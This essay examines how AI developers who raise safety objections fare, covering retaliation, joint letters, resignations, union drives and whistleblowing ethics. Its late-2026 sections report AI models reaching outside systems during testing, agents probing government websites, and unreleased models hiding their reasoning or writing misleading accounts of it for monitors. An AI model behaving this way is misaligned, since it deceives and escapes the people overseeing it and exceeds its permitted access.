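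In a single case, retaliation is less likely if an investigation began before the employee objected, and more likely if the employer's explanation keeps changing or the person who ordered the dismissal was the target of the complaint. Kim alleges both signs of retaliation. His lawsuit could also make public xAI's internal messages from September 2025, which would be better evidence than either side's statements. For the OpenAI dismissals, the public mostly has to rely on what the company chooses to release. Nolan (2026) similarly pointed out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide whether to disclose safety incidents.

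### Objectors who stayed

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, readily made violent and sexual pictures. He reported this internally and asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, but Microsoft left it on sale. Jones then published an open letter on LinkedIn, which he took down at the request of Microsoft's lawyers, and wrote to US senators. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, and to Microsoft's board. Within days, while Jones still worked at Microsoft, CNBC reported that the company had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about.

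Microsoft only partly heeded him, and only after he had gone public. His case shows that an AI company can tolerate even a persistent critic, but it became known because his internal complaints had failed. Objections that succeed quietly are harder to find, especially if a manager agreed at the first meeting. One example is the WPP engineers who talked a client out of an AI application for feeding babies. Another is probably the OpenAI employees who helped to stop adult mode, though the reports don't name them, and investors and advisers were pressing for the same result.

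Kim himself had some success before September 2025, winning a full-time safety job, a hearing with Musk and a research manager's approval for the bias study. If xAI had kept him on, few people outside the company would know about any of this.

### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

Corporate fraud offers a larger set of cases. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They found the cases mainly through shareholder lawsuits. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, a larger share than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator.

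In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, quit under duress or saw their responsibilities change significantly after speaking out. Dyck and his co-authors found it surprising that any employees talked at all.

The 82% is a poor estimate of the chance that an AI developer who objects will suffer retaliation. It comes from a few dozen people at most, all at companies where the alleged fraud became public. The sample therefore leaves out employees whose bosses fixed the accounts after a private complaint, just as the public never saw the 30 successful objectors in the invented company. People who stayed anonymous may have fared better than those whose names came out. Some companies caught in a large fraud also shrink or collapse, and people lose their jobs whether or not they spoke up.

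Estimating *d*, the added chance of dismissal in the condition for speaking up, would require following everyone who objected, including those who succeeded, and comparing them with similar colleagues who kept quiet. The fraud study could not do this, but it shows that serious consequences were common among people who exposed wrongdoing publicly under their own names. Colleagues are most likely to hear about these people.

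Fraud also differs from most AI safety concerns because it is illegal and investigators can often prove it from a company's accounts. A developer who warns that a model might one day help someone make a weapon may never be able to prove the danger was real. The lack of proof could make it easier for managers to get away with retaliation, but it could also make them less afraid of the objector and so less inclined to retaliate.

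### How one dismissal can silence others

A chilling effect occurs when remaining staff keep quiet because of what they saw happen to a colleague. Their decisions depend on why they think the colleague was dismissed, which may have little to do with the real reason. The developer in the earlier example has a job rent of $1.5 million. If they think objecting adds only five percentage points to their risk of dismissal, objecting is worthwhile once they value preventing the harm at $6.25 million. If a colleague's dismissal raises their estimate to the original 20 points, that threshold returns to $17.5 million. The developer may then keep quiet about any harm they value preventing at an amount between those two thresholds, even if the colleague really did steal documents.

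Vague rules can have a similar effect. If OpenAI had told its staff exactly what Korbak did wrong, they could avoid doing it and keep talking to METR. Without that explanation, their safest course is to avoid outside researchers altogether. Korbak and colleagues wrote that when conduct considered normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Even a justified dismissal can therefore discourage useful conversations as well as leaks if the company doesn't explain it.

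Employers want dismissals to make other staff more careful with passwords, customer data and unreleased models. But in safety work, a single conversation with an outside evaluator may be both a valuable warning and a breach of confidence, so it is hard to discourage the breach without also discouraging the warning.

There is little direct evidence of how much dismissals have discouraged other staff at any AI company from speaking up. The claim that OpenAI's staff became afraid to speak comes mainly from the three people it dismissed, who have an interest in making it but also have friends there. At xAI, Kim says most of the safety team left after his dismissal. They may have left because of it, because of the MechaHitler episode, or for better offers elsewhere. A company could count internal safety reports before and after a dismissal, but a fall might mean either that staff were frightened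 or that there was less to report.

Reassurance from management does little to solve this. OpenAI's research leader told staff that the company never retaliates, but a company that does retaliate would say the same. A full explanation would be more convincing, though it might expose confidential information, invite a lawsuit or embarrass the person dismissed. Balesni has invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three of them in writing. Publicity from the dismissed employees' side may also have made some colleagues more cautious, because those who had heard only that three people broke the rules could now read that all three believed OpenAI's reasons were false.

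## When do joint letters and resignations change a company's decision?

A developer who thinks their company is doing harm can leave, or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how people react when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. Exit hurts the organisation, but a manager who loses an engineer may never learn why. An engineer who stays and argues can explain the problem but is easier to ignore. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and more willing to argue first. Hirschman thought voice was most effective when the people using it could credibly threaten to leave.

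He also noticed that people who leave do not always escape the problem. Drivers who give up an unreliable make of car are rid of it, but parents who take their child out of a failing public school still live in a town full of its former pupils. Similarly, an AI researcher who resigns because a model might cause a catastrophe could still be harmed by it, and so has a reason to keep arguing after leaving.

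### Why numbers help

In the hiring-tool example, dismissing one objector was cheaper than the $400,000 fix only because a colleague could take over within a week. If all five members of the team refuse, the company has to spend $750,000 recruiting replacements and loses another $600,000 over the six weeks they take to learn the system. Replacing the team costs $1.35 million, more than three times as much as the fix.

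Each person's risk also falls as the group grows. Suppose management would dismiss five people over a letter, chosen at random, but no more than that because the product would suffer. If 25 people sign, each has a 20% chance of dismissal, and someone with a job rent of $1.5 million expects to lose $300,000. If 500 sign, the chance is 1% and the expected loss is $15,000. (Real managers don't choose at random, so the organisers probably run a higher risk than this.)

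Collecting many signatures is difficult partly because some people will sign only after others have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that one person's threshold can determine whether a whole group acts. In a group of ten developers who all dislike a product, the first might be willing to sign a letter alone, the second might want to see one other name, the third two, and so on up to the tenth, who wants nine. All ten would sign. If the second developer wanted two names instead of one, only the first would sign, even though the group's opinions would be almost the same.

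A public list of names helps because each person can see what the others are willing to do. In early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI used this idea in "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter against two military uses of AI. They accused US officials of playing the companies off against each other and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The Decoder counted about 225 signers early on, and the total later reached nearly 1,000.

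### Two letters that got results

In 2018 about 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, protesting against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned. Google first defended the work, then let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth as little as $9 million, although some managers hoped it would lead to much larger ones.

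The employees changed Google's decision, but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors. In February 2025, Google also removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

The OpenAI letter of November 2023 got a faster result. The directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to bring him back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

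The OpenAI employees' threat to resign was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and said it would match their pay. They therefore had much less to lose by leaving than employees usually do, and OpenAI could not easily have replaced nine-tenths of its staff. The employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Many were also loyal to him, and once 700 people had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out. The signatures don't show how much each motive mattered.

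The OpenAI staff who signed the letter accused the directors of undermining the company's mission. But the directors were legally bound to put that mission ahead of investors' returns, and the staff forced them out, so this was not ethical dissent in the usual sense. Employees with enough power to stop a reckless executive can also defeat the people whose job is to restrain one.

### Military contracts since 2024

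Google was much less willing to give way over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with Israel's government that it shares with Amazon. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count. It said they had disrupted colleagues' work, while the organisers said some had only been standing nearby. An employer can reasonably object to people occupying an office, whatever their cause. Losing a few dozen of its roughly 180,000 employees also did Google little harm.

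The "We Will Not Be Divided" signers relied on a letter alone. They wanted Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing the same uses, so any company that did what the signers wanted could expect to lose more than one contract.

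OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Altman, apparently referring to Anthropic, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. His argument has some force, because a few hundred engineers have no better claim than an elected government to decide how a country defends itself. The government's claim is weaker, though, when it is surveilling its own citizens.

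More than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers, then asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They warned that such work could lead to surveillance or autonomous weapons without employees' knowledge, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon in April 2026 anyway. The signers made up well under 1% of its workforce, compared with almost 5% in 2018, and the business at stake mattered far more to the company.

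### A petition that management supported

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, attracted more signers and less opposition than either of the other letters that year. Willison later counted 1,324 signers. Axios reported that Amodei signed it, that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing the most advanced AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The companies therefore gave up nothing immediately by agreeing, and could even benefit from a rule that also bound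 their rivals.

The letter's modest wording attracted signatories who disagreed about how great the danger was. The blogger thezvi thought, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the letter got about as much support as its content allowed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. They were probably both right, since fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

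Even so, many signers hid their names. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, includes 1,134 signers, 267 of them (24%) anonymous. Some may have feared their employers, and others strangers on the internet. By one count that thezvi quotes, signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those percentages don't measure support among staff, because the organisers seem to have focused on senior people and may never have asked many others.

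| Episode | Demand | People involved | Cost to the company of agreeing | Management's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Drop a drone-footage contract | About 4,000 signers | A small contract and hopes of bigger ones | Defended the work | Google let the contract expire |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Over 700 of about 770 staff | The directors' seats | Directors against, most executives in favour | Agreement on Altman's return within five days |
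| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Drop a contract with Israel's government | A few dozen at sit-ins | A share of $1.2 billion | Against | About 50 dismissals, contract kept |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse two military uses | Nearly 1,000 signers | Pentagon business and possible government reprisals | Negotiating with the Pentagon | Both companies made Pentagon deals |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 560 signers | The same | Close to a deal | Google announced the contract |
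| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government help in preparing for a slowdown | Over 1,300 signers | Little at first | In favour | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The number of signers had very little to do with the outcome in these cases. Nearly 1,000 people failed to keep their companies out of Pentagon deals, while a smaller group brought back a chief executive in five days because its members could all leave together. As with individual objectors, the list omits any group that persuaded its managers in private.

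### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

A union could give employees a lasting way to act together. Members vote in secret, so nobody has to be the first to sign. On 12 November 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body, to trigger a ballot at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 staff would be eligible to vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED. A union official complained that management had treated the request as "box-ticking". DeepMind said it had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and acted in good faith.

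Union organisers at DeepMind want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that could let armies automate killing. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company has replied that the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The company has a strong point, because when a British employer is forced to recognise a union, the default legal scope of bargaining is pay, hours and holidays. A right to refuse military work would need the company's agreement, even after a successful ballot.

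The researchers' strongest leverage may be that they are hard to replace. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing staff and has had no layoffs in years. These employees have an obvious interest in making their position sound strong, but the claim is plausible because rivals compete for the same few people. By 1 December the organisers were expecting a vote soon.

Another union, Prospect, had already gained access to Google's UK offices to recruit members. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, attributes this to a new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces, so the access is poor evidence that staff had changed management's mind.

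### What resignations achieved

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike, who later joined Anthropic, wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and, later that month, set up a board safety committee. The committee may have been a response to Leike's resignation, but the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had left the same week, and the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements was at its height.

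Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026 with different complaints. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and careers, and that a business built on this information would have an incentive to influence them in ways nobody yet understands. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make an organisation act on its values, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

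Hitzig's objection was specific enough for OpenAI to act on, but the company stood to earn revenue from advertising, and losing one researcher did it little harm by comparison. Sharma didn't identify a decision that Anthropic could reverse. Neither company is known to have changed a policy because of these resignations, though outsiders would find it hard to see any influence on later decisions.

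The resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, had mixed results. She joined in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently, but came to object to Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. Several others at DeepMind had resigned or were unhappy over the same issue, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

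Liguori also published DeepMind's employment agreement, which contained a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to remove the ban from existing contracts because of her campaign. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, Google said it did not apply the ban to former employees and had already changed new employees' contracts. There is no sign that her resignation affected the military contracts. Giving up Pentagon work could cost Google far more than changing an embarrassing clause.

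### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted more attention than any other. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

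Coxon's exit also encouraged two Anthropic employees who stayed to agree with him publicly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on aligning AI with human intentions, said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A manager can dismiss one departing researcher as disgruntled, but this is harder when a senior colleague with strong reasons to defend the company agrees.

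Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. On 29 September the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

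Anthropic and OpenAI would have had strong reasons to slow down even if nobody had resigned. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of security incidents in the same weeks. The day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had reached outside systems during testing. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into or probed government websites.

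The incidents may also have caused the resignation. NPR reported that the Hugging Face hack in July contributed to Coxon's decision. If the hack alarmed both him and the executives, his resignation would have preceded their change of course without doing much to cause it. In June, three months before he left, Anthropic had also called for a coordinated way to pause AI development.

His influence was probably greatest on the timing and publicity of Amodei's essay and smallest on OpenAI's pause, which its own models' behaviour explains more easily. Drafts of the essay from before 8 September would help settle the first point. On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that, to keep releases on schedule, OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing. If so, some staff had already given the same warning internally without success, and the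 company acted only after its models' behaviour had embarrassed it.

### Does resigning remove the most careful people?

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives an organisation of its best critics. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would sign a letter against a dangerous launch, and its managers would reconsider if at least 25 signed. Ten of the 30 then resign in protest over something else, and the company replaces them with ten people, only one of whom would sign. The letter gets 21 signatures, and the launch goes ahead.

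A careful researcher who moves to another AI company, as Leike did, still works in the industry. That may not help if the danger comes mainly from the least careful company, because leaving it for a more careful rival means fewer cautious people work where they are most needed. The rival may also gain an excellent researcher and use the advantage to move faster.

But staying doesn't guarantee influence. Hirschman described officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but stayed in the US government, where colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and carried on. He also saw that people can find it harder to leave as an organisation gets worse. Each new danger seems like another reason for somebody sensible to stay, and a safety researcher could reason this way for years.

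Former employees can also speak out in ways that current ones can't. Daniel Kokotajlo helped to organise the "Right to Warn" letter after he left OpenAI, and Coxon could hardly have expected to keep his job if he had accused his employer of gambling with people's lives. Developers therefore lose the most by resigning when they have real influence over decisions and would say little in public after leaving, and the least when managers have stopped listening to them and they have something specific to tell the public.

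### Doubts about unreleased models

In late November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, according to more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Employees who understood the possible consequences of a release feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

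Two dozen sources are too few to show what most of the roughly 16,000 people at the two companies think, and worried employees have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. But the companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

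The employees disagree about what the companies should do. Some think the problem can be fixed, some would keep the most powerful models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied to the second group that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is hard to dispute, because one of the models involved in the Hugging Face hack was an internal prototype. A letter calling for an end to training would address that danger, but that is a much bigger demand than the one in "Pacing the Frontier", and the executives who signed in July would have much less reason to sign again.

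## When should a developer's judgement give way to the employer's?

The Anthropic and OpenAI employees who doubt that their companies' strongest models are safe disagree about the remedy, so they can't all get what they want. Somebody has to choose, and in a company that is normally management's job. Employers have good reasons to keep this decision with management, even when a worried employee is well informed and sincere.

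In an invented case, a researcher at an AI company tests whether a new model would help an amateur plan work with a dangerous pathogen. Of 30 volunteers who use the model, 9 produce a workable plan, compared with 5 of 30 who have only a search engine. If the model gave no help, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 18% of the time. The company has added a filter that should block such requests, but the researcher has not seen a trial with the filter on. The release is two weeks away and is lawful, because no law covers the question. The researcher puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, while her manager puts it at 1% and wants to go ahead.

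### The case for letting managers decide

The manager may know things the researcher doesn't, such as that another team has tested the filter or that hospitals are waiting for the model. The manager also has to weigh the one trial the researcher knows very well against the release's other effects, including the benefits a delay would postpone. If the release goes badly, the board can dismiss the executives who approved it and customers can sue the company, but nobody will hold the researcher to account for the benefits lost if she wrongly stops it.

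A developer's colleagues may also disagree with her. If a company gave way to her because she was worried, it would have to overrule another specialist who read the same results and found them reassuring.

Many business ethicists think employees owe their firm some loyalty, though weightier duties can override it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*. Others see employment as only an exchange of labour for money. Even on that view, a researcher who was given access to company secrets because she promised to keep them has a reason to keep them. But almost everyone accepts some limits on managers' authority. Few defenders of at-will employment, for example, would let an employer dismiss someone for refusing to commit a crime.

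Confidentiality also protects people outside the company. The researcher's report includes the questions that got the best plans out of the model. Publishing it would show rivals how the company runs its tests and would give instructions to the amateur she is worried about.

Developers, like their employers, are unelected. Strümke and colleagues want to protect developers from their employers, but they concede that developers should not be at the centre of decisions about what is ethical.

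But nobody elected the executives either. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI and signed the "Right to Warn" letter, applies the democratic argument to the companies too. Saunders (2024) told a US Senate hearing that scientists and the public must have a say in how an organisation reduces the dangers of its technology, if those dangers are serious and affect everybody. His *Principles for the AGI Race* also urges people making high-risk decisions to seek "as broad and legitimate authority" as circumstances allow. By that standard, a decision by the research staff is hardly better than an order from the chief executive. The democratic argument for deferring to managers is strongest when they work within limits set by a legislature, and in the pathogen case no legislature has set any.

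### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument for restraint doesn't depend on managers being wiser than their staff. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can make something happen by acting alone.

Suppose that publishing the pathogen trial would do more harm than good, and that each person with access to it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly believing the opposite. If *N* people have access, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9*ᴺ*. That is 10% for one person, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. The risk rises even if everyone is equally careful, because it takes only one mistaken person to publish. If the five decided by majority vote, the chance of wrongly publishing would be under 1%.

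Bostrom and colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. In one of their examples, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked in the late 1970s, and all had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They argued that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping countries that wanted the bomb.

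Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can pool their evidence, or give their own judgement less weight because nobody else has acted. They can also follow a vote or an existing rule while still disagreeing with it, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought".

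*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works out how far people can get by marking down their own judgement. In one example, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time. Without any discussion, the best rule of this kind is for anyone who favours publishing to do so with a probability of only about 15%. The essay's formulas give these results:

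| How the 15 people decide | Chance they publish when it would do harm | Chance they stay silent when publishing would help |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own impression | 99% | Almost zero |
| Each marks down their own impression | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting does so much better because it uses what all 15 people know. A manager's order uses that knowledge only if the manager has consulted them. Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting the tallest person decide would also avoid the unilateralist's curse. The curse is therefore an argument for some shared procedure, but the employer still has to show that management's is a good one.

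Employers can also suffer from the unilateralist's curse. If five AI companies each decide alone whether a new kind of model is safe, the most optimistic will release it, and an employee's warning may be the only check. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most people cleared to read the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so an imagined vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a vote might have to include outsiders. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may do some good where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone.

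Those pressures are strong at AI companies, where a developer can lose millions of dollars by speaking out. If fear cut each person's chance of wrongly publishing from 10% to 1%, the chance that at least one of twenty people would do so would fall from 88% to 18%. But fear would also prevent justified disclosures.

### The dispute over the "Right to Warn" letter

The most contentious demand in the June 2024 letter was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected in posts on X, which the blogger Zvi reproduced at length in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam thought whistleblower protections had to exist and that the spirit of the letter was sensible. But he said the demand amounted to "carte blanche" for safety staff to reveal confidential information whenever they personally thought it right. He argued that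 a narrower right to discuss risks without confidential material would have been enough.

His other objection concerned trust. He wrote that AI companies had long let their staff worry publicly about catastrophe on the one condition that they did not share confidential information. If safety staff claimed a right to break that condition, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. The safety staff would then know less and have less influence.

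Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this doesn't have to happen. Colleagues had included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they didn't want to release something with a serious problem and trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that product teams will tolerate someone who objects internally, but it doesn't show that they would tolerate someone who might later go to a newspaper.

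In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, who signed the letter, responds to the charge that it would let employees disclose whatever they like. He distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another company copy a system, from the much wider category of confidential information, which can include managers saying in a meeting that they don't care about fairness. In his example of proper conduct, an employee called Eve reports a concern anonymously and the company has 30 days to respond. When it doesn't, she talks to a reporter and reveals as little as she can. Saunders says she would have been wrong to ignore the anonymous process and post technical secrets on Twitter.

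Another signatory, Jacob Hilton, explained why the signatories wanted a fallback. OpenAI had promised to test its models under a safety policy he considered thorough, but the public had no good way to check whether it was doing so. An employee who saw the company break its promise could complain only to the company.

The signatories answered much of Achiam's objection, but not all of it. Under the letter's wording, staff could go public until an adequate anonymous process existed, so at most companies they could have done so immediately. Saunders also wrote that this freedom covered all confidential information related to a concern, which includes trade secrets. And the employee would presumably judge whether a process had failed.

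Zvi took a position between the two sides. He didn't think the demand amounted to carte blanche, but he thought it went too far. In an extreme case, he thought, employees should break the rules and accept the consequences. He thought a company could fairly dismiss someone for publishing its secrets, but should not sue them or have them blacklisted. This would discourage careless leaks, though a person who turned out to be right would still lose their job.

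### Two tests for whistleblowing

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a test for when an employee should go public about an unsafe product. In the version in the University of Arkansas' *DeGeorge's Conditions*, going public is permissible if the product will do serious harm and the employee has told their superiors, then tried every channel inside the company, including the board. It becomes a duty only if the employee also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice.

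The pathogen researcher has told her manager but not the board, so she is not yet permitted to go public. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* is less strict and requires her to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger and her own safety. Even so, two weeks is probably long enough for her to write to a director.

Suppose the board sides with the manager. Whether the researcher may then go public depends on whether a 10% chance of catastrophe counts as serious harm. De George wrote about harm that a product "will" do, which fits a car with a faulty fuel tank better than a model that might one day help a criminal. If a small chance of a huge harm is enough, almost anyone with a frightening theory and some persistence may go public, because De George requires convincing evidence only when going public is a duty. That standard does little to prevent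 the unilateralist's curse.

The researcher has no duty to go public about the pathogen risk, since 9 successes against 5 would not convince an impartial observer that the model is dangerous. But if she has confirmed that nobody ran the trial with the filter on, she has strong evidence for that narrower claim. *A justification of whistleblowing* requires any justified disclosure to be informative, truthful and supported by evidence. She could meet all three requirements by saying exactly what the company had not tested and admitting that her own trial was small.

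Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard theory, which emphasises preventing harm, did not fit what real whistleblowers do. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. He testified to the commission that investigated the disaster, when it was too late to save the crew. (A defender of De George could answer that honest testimony helps to prevent the next accident.) Davis thought the whistleblower's obligation came "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*).

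Under Davis's later account, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employee must speak out if she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she publicly reveals what she knows. In the pathogen case, whether she should speak out therefore depends on how the company uses her trial. If it cites the trial as proof that the model is safe, she is helping to mislead the public and has a strong reason to correct the record, however small the danger turns out to be. If the company has been honest and simply judges the risk differently, the release is hard to call seriously wrong, and she has no duty under Davis's account to go public.

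His account is also oddly limited to people who still work for the firm. By this definition, Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo were not whistleblowers because they criticised OpenAI after leaving, even though leaving did not change what they knew.

### From refusing to going public

Both tests are about going public, but the researcher can take several earlier steps first, and a mistake at any of them would do less damage. Suppose that preventing a real disaster would spare the people affected 100 units of harm, and that any one step would prevent it. If acting on a false alarm does *C* units of harm, acting is worthwhile when the chance of a real danger is above *C* / (100 + *C*). The values of *C* below are invented.

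| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to work on the release | 1 | 1% |
| Objecting inside the company | 2 | 2% |
| Telling a regulator | 10 | 9% |
| Going public | 50 | 33% |

A researcher who refuses to work on a release leaves the decision with her manager, who can give the work to somebody else, so sincere conviction is enough to justify refusing. She would need stronger grounds if nobody else could do the work, because her refusal would then block the release.

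By objecting internally, the researcher is asking other people to spend time on her concern and perhaps to delay the launch, so she owes them her data, including the 18% figure that weakens her case. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) contrasts the view that reporting wrongdoing is an extraordinary act of conscience with the view that it is an ordinary duty that helps an organisation correct itself. Telling managers about a worrying result is plainly part of a safety researcher's job.

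Telling a regulator discloses company secrets, but to officials who may be able to check the developer's claim and keep the details private. Her 10% estimate is just high enough to justify a report. If she learns that colleagues saw the same results and did nothing, and fear doesn't explain their silence, she might lower her estimate to 5%, which would be too low.

Rejecting a researcher's objection doesn't make the danger she described any more likely. If her manager and the board explain their reasons, she should probably become less confident, because people with more information have considered her argument and disagreed. If they refuse to look at the data, she learns little about the model, but she has a better idea of how far she can trust the company's procedure.

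Going public requires the most confidence because she can't take the information back. Her confidence is 10%, well below the 33% she would need to publish the full trial. If she says only that the company has not tested its filter against this danger, and leaves out the questions and the plans, a false alarm might do 10 units of harm instead of 50. The threshold would then fall to 9%, but the company could more easily deny a warning with so little detail.

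## What protection does the law give?

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company in California tests whether a model could help someone plan work with a pathogen. She finds a danger but nothing illegal. She reports the danger to her manager, then to an official and finally to a journalist, and the company dismisses her for mishandling confidential data. Under most whistleblower laws, she can challenge the dismissal only if she had reason to think that releasing the model was illegal.

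Lawmakers had good reasons for this rule. A judge can compare a company's conduct with a statute, but has no similar standard for judging a scientist's estimate of a 10% risk. Employers also know in advance which reports they must not punish. But the rule suits fraud much better than a technology whose dangers legislators have barely begun to regulate.

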